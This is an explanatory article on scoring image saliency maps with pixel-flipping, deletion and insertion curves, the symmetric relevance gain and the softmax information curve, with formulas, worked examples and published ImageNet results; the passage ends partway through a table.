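# Scoring saliency maps with insertion and deletion curves and the softmax information curve

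## Saliency maps and the problem of grading them

A saliency map (also called an attribution map) assigns each pixel of an image a number for how much it mattered to one prediction of one model. Researchers usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the image, so that a reader can check whether a network labelled a picture "goldfish" because of the fish or because of the bowl around it. Dozens of procedures, called attribution methods, produce these maps, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction, so anyone who relies on a map needs a way to judge how good it is. Insertion and deletion curves and the softmax information curve attempt to provide one. To compute them, researchers change the image's pixels in the order the map ranks them and record what happens to the model's output.

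### From logits to a map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one raw number, a logit, for each class it can name. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Because every class shares the denominator, a class's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. If the logits for cat, dog and car are 5, 3 and 1, the cat's probability is about 0.87. Covering the dog so that its logit falls to 0 raises the cat's probability to about 0.98, although the cat's logit is still 5. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason. Most of the tests still use the probability. The target class score is whichever output a test uses for the class being explained.

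Simonyan and colleagues also supplied the simplest attribution method, the plain gradient, which measures how fast the class score would change under a tiny change to each pixel. The recent textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still starts from it and describes the maps as noisy. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, made the deeper objection that a gradient shows which changes would make an image more or less car-like, not what in the image already counts as evidence for a car. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, described the product as a first-order estimate of the change in output from setting the input to zero.

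Both methods break down where the output has levelled off, because a network that is already certain barely responds to small changes. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), gets around this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually black, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

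Here $z(t)$ is the image a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i F$ is the gradient of the model's output $F$ for pixel $i$. The values for all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs on the two images. A drawback of the first factor is that a pixel that matches the reference image always gets zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models.

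Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, changes the gradient during the backward pass. It drops negative gradients and those at units whose input was negative in the forward pass, which gives sharper pictures, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains. *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, showed that this sharpness can mislead, since on a photograph of a cat and a dog Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for either class. The paper's own method, also called Grad-CAM, takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. The result separates the cat from the dog but is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network.

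Three other methods score regions of the image or use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. On photographs, LIME scores superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the target class score the model gives the masked image. XRAI (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) divides the image into overlapping segments and sums the Integrated Gradients values in each, using both a black and a white reference image so that dark objects count too. It then builds the map by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest total per unit of area.

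### No true map to compare with

A classifier's accuracy is easy to check against labeled photographs. A saliency map is harder to grade because the photographs have no labels for the pixels that a given network relied on, and people can't work out which pixels those were by looking at the picture.

Knowing the model's function exactly does not settle which attribution is correct either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and 3 respectively. The final output is 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, credits half to each. The researchers call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what fact would decide it.

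They also doubted that experiments could make up for the missing answer. A poor result may come from the altered images, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, and they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms instead. Samek and colleagues similarly noted that a random classifier will produce random heatmaps, so a map that looks bad can still accurately reflect how a bad model works.

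A common substitute for ground truth is a box that a person has drawn around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues turned Grad-CAM maps into boxes and reported a localisation error of 56.51% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 61.12% for plain gradients on the same network. The pointing game is a simpler test in which a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object.

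Petsiuk and colleagues explain why comparing a saliency map with a box around the object is a flawed test of explanations. A classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. A map that marks the road is then right about the classifier, but it loses points against a box around the car. A map that marks only the car does well because it matches a person's idea of the picture. Agreement with the box is called localisation, while accuracy about what the model did is called faithfulness. A map can do well on either one and badly on the other.

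Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, studied a network that reads handwritten digits and found high scores on empty pixels beside the strokes of a 3. The scores made sense because ink there would turn the 3 into an 8. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that blurring the spoon in a picture of chocolate sauce lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring the jar, probably because spoons are common in the training images for that class. Their method looks for whatever affects the score, and they did not expect it to be especially good at localisation. On the pointing game it reached 37.49%, below Grad-CAM's 41.10% and above the 27.93% from always pointing at the centre of the image.

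A good localisation score against bounding boxes is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful to the model. We would expect the important pixels for most objects to lie on the object, and Samek and colleagues noticed that heatmaps look more intuitive as classifiers get more accurate, though this is not guaranteed. A bad score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model uses.

### The four steps that the tests share

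The alternative is to test the map on the model. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered, removing those pixels should weaken the prediction, and supplying them should restore it. Every test of this kind has the same four steps.

1. Rank the pixels, or small regions, from most to least important according to the map.
2. Alter the image in that order, either by removing the top-ranked pixels first or by starting from a blank or blurred picture and putting them back.
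3. Run the model on each altered image and read its output, usually the target class score.
4. Plot the readings as a curve and reduce the curve to one number, usually an area.

Attribution methods often include the middle steps too. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 existing methods, including LIME and RISE, by three choices: how the method removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. A test and the method it scores may therefore alter the image in much the same way, and a method can score well partly because it removes pixels as the test does.

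Most of the problems start in the second step, because removing a pixel means putting something in its place, such as black, grey, blur or noise. This substitute is called the replacement value. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that any replacement adds evidence of its own. For example, a patch of plain green may pass for grass and raise the score for "giraffe". The altered picture may also be an out-of-distribution image, one unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output on it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, noting that a score might drop simply because the altered image is unlike the training data.

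Papers in this field use "baseline" for the replacement value in the test, for the reference image in the attribution method Integrated Gradients, and for a control such as a random pixel order. A sentence about "the effect of the baseline" can refer to any of the three.

### From pixel flipping to deletion masks

In 2015, Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping, the predecessor of these tests, to check layer-wise relevance propagation, their method for passing a prediction back through a network so that the pixel scores add up to the output. On handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is either black or white, they could remove a pixel by reversing its sign. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the score of the correct digit fall quickly, and eventually another digit scored higher. Flipping pixels with scores near zero lowered the correct digit's score far more slowly.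 They called the analysis semi-quantitative and foresaw a difficulty with photographs, where a grey box may hide a flower but does little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Bach and three of their co-authors carried the idea over to photographs in the same year. Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the top-ranked regions with random noise, one after another, for 100 steps. That altered 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the noise, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

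$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after removing $k$ regions, $L$ is the number of steps, and the result is averaged over all images. The AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve. A steep fall makes the AOPC large, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for a score that measures the area under a removal curve.

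Layer-wise relevance propagation performed best on all three collections. All five authors had helped to develop it, which is a reason for some caution, although they argued that the test does not depend on the method's rule for distributing its scores. A more telling result was that gradient maps did worse than a random order of regions on one collection, SUN397. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues attributed the failure to images that lay outside its training data. The AOPC is still in use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates it formally and includes an average over random replacements in the definition.

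In 2017 two groups turned the question round. They stopped grading a finished map and searched for the region that would do best. Fong and Vedaldi described a "deletion game", which looks for the smallest mask that makes the score collapse:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the image stays and 0 where it is removed, and $\Phi$ carries out the removal by blur, noise or a constant colour. The first term penalizes the deleted area, and the second is the target class score after deletion. A matching "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. Such an answer is easy to check by hand. On a picture of a truck, for example, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

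An unconstrained search also produced masks that fooled the network without removing the object. For example, one mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky beside a pole that it should have deleted. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi learned a coarse mask, penalised abrupt changes in it and shifted it slightly at random. Blur caused fewer problems than noise or a constant colour, which create sharp contrasts more easily.

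Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel, named the two targets. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. The two can look very different. In one photograph of seals, a scrap with part of a face and some whiskers kept the classifier more than 90% confident, whereas destroying the prediction meant covering a much larger area. To grade a map without masking anything, they cut out the tightest rectangle around the salient region, resized it and gave it to the classifier:

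$$s(a,p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

Here $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower scores are better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores about −1.16, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. Cropping avoids artificial patches, but it makes the score depend on a rectangle, so a map that marks two small details in opposite corners is scored on the whole image.

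In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues returned to grading finished maps, with a deletion score for removing pixels in the map's order and an insertion score for revealing them in that order. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, mistakenly credit both scores to Fong and Vedaldi, who used their games to search for a mask. In 2019, Kapishnikov and colleagues added the softmax information curve, which plots the recovered score against the compressed file size of a partly sharpened image. They related it to the smallest sufficient region, but they wanted to rank every region because the smallest one alone leaves out weaker evidence that may still be useful or troubling.

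## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

The appendix of the RISE paper (Petsiuk et al.) gives both scores as short algorithms with the same inputs: a model $f$ that returns the target class score, an image $I$, a saliency map, and a number $N$ of pixels to change at each step. Computing the deletion score takes five steps.

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the score, $h_0 = f(I)$.
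2. Take the $N$ highest-ranked pixels that are still in place and set them to zero.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero. Call the number of rounds $n$.
5. Plot each score $h_i$ against $i/n$, the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image. Each round replaces the next $N$ blurred pixels with the originals, again from the top of the ranking, until the copy matches the photograph. The area comes from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines:

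$$\mathrm{Area} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{n-1} + \frac{h_n}{2}\right)$$

The score is close to a plain average of the readings. If the target class score is a probability, a deletion score of 0.11 means that the model assigned the class an average probability of about 11% as the image was deleted. The first and last readings are the same for every map of the same image, so two maps can differ only in the readings in between.

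The printed insertion algorithm mistakenly records $f(I)$ as the first reading, although the first image is the blurred one. The error would hardly matter in practice, because the first reading has half weight and the error shifts every map's score on a given image by the same amount.

Some details are left to whoever runs the test. A pixel value of zero is black in a raw image, but mid-grey if the software has already subtracted the average colour of the training images. Methods such as LIME give every pixel in a patch the same value, so the tester needs a rule for breaking ties. The documentation of Xplique, an explainability toolbox from the French research project DEEL, warns against taking absolute values before ranking, since that can rank pixels that count against the class among the most important. Both scores depend only on the order of the map's values, not on their size.

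### Why deletion uses a constant and insertion uses blur

Petsiuk and colleagues also worried about replacements that add false evidence. In their example, an oval region revealed on a plain canvas may look like a balloon, perhaps one with a picture printed on it, and the model may give "balloon" a high probability. A blurred canvas reduces this problem because the revealed region no longer has a sharp outline, and the blur still hides most of the fine detail.

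They also report that the blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of all the methods, and give this as their reason for adopting it. This is a weak reason by itself, because a blurred photograph still contains broad shapes and colours, so a higher score may come from the canvas rather than the map.

Deletion aims to make the prediction fail as quickly as possible. Blur works poorly for this because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore replace deleted pixels with a constant value. The balloon problem remains, since a blank patch also has an outline, and using a different replacement value can change how the same methods rank.

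### The first ImageNet scores

Petsiuk and colleagues scored four methods on the ImageNet validation images, with each map explaining the model's top-ranked class. RISE used 8,000 random masks per image for the ResNet50 network and 4,000 for VGG16. The sliding-window method hides a 64-by-64-pixel square at one position after another and records how the score changes. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs of RISE.

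| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 ± 0.0005 | 0.0980 ± 0.0025 | 0.7267 ± 0.0006 | 0.6663 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column, and the other three methods kept the same order throughout. RISE's lead over LIME on deletion with VGG16 is less secure, because the difference was 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of RISE's own score. RISE also builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, as the deletion test does, so it may have had an advantage on deletion. This cannot explain the whole result, because RISE also led on insertion, where the test used blur.

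The paper describes the scores as better on ResNet50 and calls this intuitive, since ResNet50 is the better classifier. The table supports this only for insertion, because all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. This is probably because a more confident model raises the whole curve, which improves an insertion score and worsens a deletion score. A difference between two models' scores may therefore have little to do with the quality of their maps.

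### What is enough and what is needed

The two scores ranked these four methods in the same order, but they measure different things. To see how, suppose an image has four patches. Patch A shows an animal's face, B and C each show half of its body, and D is background. The model's score is 0.9 if A is visible or if B and C both are. It is 0.3 if A is hidden and only one of B and C is visible, and 0.1 otherwise.

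Map X ranks the patches A, D, B, C. Map Y ranks them B, A, C, D. With the same blank replacement in both tests, the readings are:

| Patches changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, map X | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Insertion, map Y | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Deletion, map X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Deletion, map Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

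Map X has the better insertion score, and map Y has the better deletion score. The face alone is enough for the model to score 0.9, so X, which ranks the face first, gets the highest possible insertion score. The curve is flat after that, so ranking the useless background second doesn't lower X's insertion score. That ranking does worsen X's deletion score, because the body still holds the model's score at 0.9 after the face is removed, and removing the background next leaves it there.

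Map Y makes a different mistake by ranking half of the body above the face. This lowers its insertion score, because the model's score is only 0.3 when half of the body is visible. The mistake doesn't affect its deletion score, because the model's score stays at 0.9 until both A and one of the body patches are removed, in either order.

Insertion therefore measures which parts of the image are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion measures which are necessary. These differ when the image contains redundant evidence. In a photograph of two cats, either cat may be enough for the label "cat", but the model will keep predicting "cat" until both are removed. A single map can still do well on both tests. The order A, B, C, D gets the best possible score on each, 0.80 on insertion and 0.45 on deletion.

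Without redundancy or any other interaction between patches, the tests could not disagree. Suppose each patch adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else is visible. Every amount that leaves the deletion curve then appears on the insertion curve at the same step, so the two readings always have the same total. For every map,

$$\mathrm{Insertion} + \mathrm{Deletion} = f(\text{full image}) + f(\text{blank image})$$

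and an improvement on one score is an equal improvement on the other. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a related result for linear models: the attribution methods that are best on deletion are also best on insertion.

In the four-patch example, the right-hand side is 1.0, but the deletion and insertion scores add up to 1.45 for map X and 1.10 for map Y because of the redundancy. Evidence that works only in combination lowers the total instead. If an image has two patches and the score is 0.9 with both visible and 0.1 otherwise, both areas are 0.30 and the total is only 0.60.

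Researchers who explain text classifiers use one-step versions of the two tests. They keep only the selected words and measure how much of the score remains (sufficiency), or delete those words and measure how much is lost (comprehensiveness). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a case where the two measures disagree, using four features and a full score of 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 leaves 6, so 2 and 3 are the better explanation by sufficiency. Deleting 2 and 3 leaves 5, while deleting 3 and 4 leaves 1, so 3 and 4 are the better explanation by comprehensiveness. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

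The same paper argues that neither test is always the right one. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the list alone doesn't show which. The choice of test depends on how someone will use the explanation. An engineer who wants to know whether a model would still work without a watermark is asking about dependence, which an insertion score doesn't measure.

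### Removing the least important pixels first

Deletion can also run backwards, from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If the map is good, the early removals take away only unimportant pixels, the score stays high, and the curve falls late. A larger area is then better. Let $D(\pi)$ be the area under the removal curve for a pixel order $\pi$, and let $\pi^{r}$ be the same order reversed. The two removal scores are

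$$\mathrm{MIF} = D(\pi), \qquad \mathrm{LIF} = D(\pi^{r})$$

for "most influential first" and "least influential first". The idea is nearly as old as pixel flipping. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared removal from the top, removal from the bottom and removal in random order, and the score fell fastest when the highest-scoring pixels went first.

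Removing the least important pixels first is an insertion test run in reverse. For map X, a tester removes patches C, B, D and A, in that order. The model receives the same images as in the insertion test, in the opposite order, so the area is again 0.80. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes the same identity for text, where the curves for removing and adding words contain the same values in reverse. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, treats insertion and least-important-first removal as equivalent and links them to sufficiency. It treats removing the most important parts first as the test of necessity.

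The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant but insert pixels into a blurred image, so their insertion test isn't their deletion test run backwards.

The deletion score, or something very close to it, is called MoRF ("most relevant first") in DFKI's catalogue, PF-AUC in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), and DAUC in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022).

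### The gap between the two removal orders

The symmetric relevance gain combines both removal orders in one number. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, start from a control, the average area $R$ under the curve when pixels disappear in random order. They then measure how far the map beats the control in each direction:

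$$\mathrm{MRG} = R - \mathrm{MIF}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - R$$

The symmetric relevance gain is the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

The control cancels out, so nobody has to run the random orders to compute the final score. On a plot, the gain is the area between the two removal curves. Higher is better, a random map gets zero on average, and a negative value means that the ranking is closer to upside down. (Blücher and colleagues swap "higher better" and "lower better" beside one of their equations, but their diagram and later formulas have the directions given here.)

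Combining the two orders is useful because each works well only under some conditions. If the replacement value is harsh, even random removal destroys the prediction quickly, so $R$ is close to zero and removal from the top can't do much better than random removal. If the replacement is gentle, random removal barely harms the prediction, so $R$ is close to one and removal from the bottom can't do much better. MRG can't exceed $R$ and LRG can't exceed $1 - R$, so the limit for their sum is always one.

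Blücher and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. As $R$ rose, the curves of different attribution methods moved further apart for removal from the top (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together for removal from the bottom (−0.92).

The four-patch example has an $R$ of 0.625, averaged over all possible orders:

| Score | Map X: A, D, B, C | Map Y: B, A, C, D | Order A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
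| MRG | −0.025 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| LRG | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| SRG | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Map Y has a better combined score than map X, but the combined scores of 0.15 and 0.20 don't show why. Map X was excellent at insertion and slightly worse than random at deletion, so the separate insertion and deletion scores are worth reporting as well.

The last column also shows that no order of these four patches can score above 0.35, far below the limit of one. A gain close to one is possible only when a tiny part of the image accounts for the whole prediction, so a low score may reflect how widely the model's evidence is spread. In one of Blücher and colleagues' benchmarks, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, plain gradients 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23.

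Across 40 combinations of model, patch size and replacement value, removal from the top produced 17 different rankings of methods, removal from the bottom produced 23, and the symmetric gain produced 7. Picard and colleagues later tested a wider set of replacement values and found that the symmetric gain's rankings still depended on the value chosen.

Picard and colleagues write the gain as insertion minus deletion, which is correct as long as both scores use the same replacement. Subtracting the published RISE figures for ResNet50 gives 0.62 for RISE and 0.55 for Grad-CAM, but these are not symmetric relevance gains, because insertion uses a blurred image and deletion uses a blank one. A half-blurred image usually keeps more evidence than a half-blank one, so even a random order would probably get a positive difference. The difference can still rank methods that are all scored the same way,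 but an uninformative map can no longer be expected to score zero.

Other papers call the same gap the area between perturbation curves, or ABPC. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to score maps for 200 photographs. DFKI's catalogue also lists a weighted version, in which early removals count more than late ones.

### Probabilities, logits and normalised scores

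Petsiuk and colleagues measure the probability of the class. Picard and colleagues define both scores with the logit instead and add up the readings. With $S_c$ as the logit of the class and $x^{(i)}$ as the image after $i$ of its $d$ pixels have gone, their deletion score is

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} S_c\left(x^{(i)}\right)$$

Summing the readings instead of averaging them gives a larger score but doesn't change how the maps rank. Using logits instead of probabilities can change the ranking. Suppose there are two classes, the other class's logit stays at 0, and each deletion curve has two readings between its endpoints. The class's logit is 6 and then 0 under map P, and 3 and then 2 under map Q. Q ranks higher on deletion because its average logit is lower, 2.5 against 3. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.998 and 0.50 for P, and 0.95 and 0.88 for Q. With probabilities,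 P ranks higher because its average is lower, 0.75 against 0.92.

The reversal happens because a probability near one barely changes when the logit changes. A probability curve can therefore stay flat while the model loses much of its evidence, a loss that a logit curve would show. A class's logit is also unaffected by changes that affect only the rival classes. But logits have no fixed range, so a few images with very large logits can dominate an average over a dataset.

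Other variants rescale the curve. Gomez and colleagues divide every reading by the highest one:

$$\tilde{h}_k = \frac{h_k}{\max_j h_j}$$

They present this as part of the original scores, but the algorithms in the RISE paper contain no such step, and it can change which map scores better. Suppose one map's deletion curve has readings of 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and another's has 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Their areas are 0.50 and 0.47, so the second map is slightly better. Dividing each area by its curve's peak gives 0.56 and 0.78, which makes the first map much better. The first map benefits from its higher peak, even though that peak came from a poor choice of top-ranked pixels, whose removal raised the score from 0.6 to 0.9.

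Dividing by the score of the intact image avoids this problem, because that score is the same for every map. This can't change the order of the maps on a single image, but it can change their order when scores are averaged over many images, since images with low intact scores now count as much as those with high ones.

Some tests use accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each step. This gives one curve for the whole dataset. The curve is easy to read, but it doesn't show drops in confidence that leave the top class unchanged.

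### Step size and the number of model runs

A standard ImageNet input has 50,176 pixels (224 by 224). Removing them one at a time would take more than 50,000 model runs per curve, so testers remove them in batches. Xplique uses 10 steps by default. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) masks another 5% of the pixels at each step, for 20 steps in total.

The order of pixels within a batch has no effect on the score. If the four patches above change two at a time, maps X and Y both score 0.70 on insertion, so X loses its lead. The most detail is lost at the start of the curve, where good maps change the model's score most. Suppose removing 1% of the pixels makes the model's score fall abruptly from 0.9 to 0.1 under one map, while a second map needs 9%. The true areas are about 0.11 and 0.17. With 10 steps, both falls happen before the second reading, so both maps get an area of 0.14. The hidden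 difference of more than 0.06 is larger than the gap between RISE and Grad-CAM on deletion with ResNet50, which was less than 0.02.

Xplique's documentation warns that the number of steps can change the score drastically and recommends more steps for inputs with many features. It gives a similar warning about the maximum share of the input that the test removes. Stopping early can make sense if the order of the least important pixels doesn't matter, but it produces a different score. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings of evaluation metrics can produce large shifts in the results for several methods and models. As a defence, it proposes ranking methods across many settings.

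A curve with $n$ steps needs $n + 1$ runs of the model. Comparing five methods on 1,000 images with 224 steps and both scores takes 2.25 million runs, against 110,000 with 10 steps. Random replacement values require more runs, since each step then needs several draws. Filling the gaps with a generative model takes even more computation, and Blücher and colleagues offer the symmetric gain partly so that a simpler replacement needing less computation can be used.

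Scoring a map can take much less computation than making it or much more, depending on the attribution method. A RISE map for ResNet50 takes 8,000 runs of the model, so the 450 runs for the two curves add less than 6%. A Grad-CAM map takes one forward and one backward pass, so the same 450 runs take hundreds of times as much computation as making the map.

Gomez and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by removing one cell of the original, coarse saliency map at a time. A 7 by 7 map then needs 49 steps, and a 14 by 14 map needs 196. The drawback is that when maps come from different methods, each method gets its own step size. Using the same batches for all methods removes that difference.

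Large comparisons still require a lot of computation, even with a small sample of images. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) used the symmetric gain to compare many combinations of image segmentation and attribution method on three networks. It used 1,000 images (2% of the ImageNet validation set) and needed close to a billion model runs.

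## How the softmax information curve is computed

The softmax information curve (SIC) weighs revealed pixels by how much they add to the size of the compressed image file, whereas an insertion curve counts every pixel equally. A map does well on the SIC if it recovers the model's score with few extra bytes. Kapishnikov and colleagues paired the SIC with the accuracy information curve (AIC), which tracks how often the model classifies the image correctly. They call both performance information curves, which other papers shorten to PIC.

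### From a blurred photograph to one number

The computation has seven steps.

1. Blur the image so that most of its detail disappears.
2. Pick a threshold, such as the top 5% of pixels in the map's order, and restore those pixels to full sharpness. The result is a bokeh image. The name comes from photography, where bokeh is the soft blur around a subject in focus.
3. Save the bokeh image as a lossless WebP file, and divide its size by the size of the original saved in the same format. This ratio is the information level.
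4. Run the classifier on the bokeh image, and divide its softmax score for the original label by the score it gave the intact image. This ratio is the recovered share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at a series of thresholds, so that each image yields a set of points.
6. Do the same for every image in the dataset, and sort all the points into bins by information level.
7. Take the median recovered share in each bin, join the medians into a curve and measure the area under it.

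In symbols, let $I$ be the original image, $\tilde{I}$ its blurred copy, and $M_t$ a mask that is 1 for the top-ranked share $t$ of the pixels and 0 elsewhere. The bokeh image is

$$B_t = M_t \odot I + (1 - M_t) \odot \tilde{I}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The information level $u_t$ and the recovered share $r_t$ are

$$u_t = \frac{\mathrm{size}(B_t)}{\mathrm{size}(I)}, \qquad r_t = \frac{P_c(B_t)}{P_c(I)}$$

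with size measured in bytes. If the original takes up 120 kB and scores 0.8, and a bokeh image takes up 30 kB and scores 0.6, the point lies at an information level of 0.25 and a recovered share of 0.75.

For the AIC, step 4 records only whether the classifier gets the bokeh image right, written $a_t = 1$ for a correct answer and $a_t = 0$ for a wrong one. Step 7 takes the mean instead of the median. With $j$ running over the images and $b$ standing for one bin, the two curves are

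$$\mathrm{SIC}(b) = \mathrm{median}\{\, r_{j,t} : u_{j,t} \in b \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{AIC}(b) = \mathrm{mean}\{\, a_{j,t} : u_{j,t} \in b \,\}$$

and the score for an attribution method is the area under either curve, where higher is better. Papers use the same abbreviations for the curve and for its area. The AIC has no division by the original result, so if the model gets some of the intact images wrong, its curve will normally end below 1.

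The median matters because the recovered share has no upper limit. Suppose an intact image scores 0.05 and one of its bokeh images scores 0.20, perhaps because the blur hides a competing object, so the recovered share is 4. In a bin with shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 4, the mean is 1.44 but the median is 0.8. However, the median can hide complete failures on a minority of images. Shares of 0, 0, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 have a median of 0.9, although two of the five images recovered none of the original score. The AIC would fall to about 0.6 in that bin.

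Because points from all images are pooled, two methods' medians at an information level of 0.1 may describe different images. If a method's maps have scattered pixels, the files are large even at low thresholds, so few of its points fall in the lowest bins, and those few come mostly from photographs that compress unusually. An insertion test avoids this problem because every image contributes one reading at every step.

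Kapishnikov and colleagues mention the median only in a figure caption, but later accounts treat it as part of the definition. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, gives the same definition, with binned file sizes and median softmax ratios. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) instead describes the vertical axis of the SIC as the entropy of the softmax output, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Entropy differs from the softmax ratio. If a model classifies a terrier as a cushion with high confidence, the entropy is low, but the recovered share for "terrier" is close to zero. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) does plot the model's uncertainty against the information in the image, but calls the result an entropy information curve.

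### Why file size instead of area

Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons not to plot the recovered share against the fraction of pixels restored, although this would be simpler and insertion curves use the same horizontal axis.

A grainy saliency map can spread a small number of restored pixels over much of the image, while a connected map that restores the same number covers only one patch. Both maps are at the same point on an area axis, which the researchers think heavily penalises methods that produce coherent regions. They find this counterintuitive because people need more mental effort to read a cluttered picture.

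The other is that a few pixels along an outline can give a viewer more information than many pixels from a smooth surface. Their example is a sketch of a cat, which is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur with the same number of pixels.

Changing the axis can reverse a comparison between two saliency maps. In an invented example, the original photograph takes up 100 kB, one map marks a compact region, and the other marks scattered pixels.

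| Map | Area restored | File size | Information level | Recovered share |
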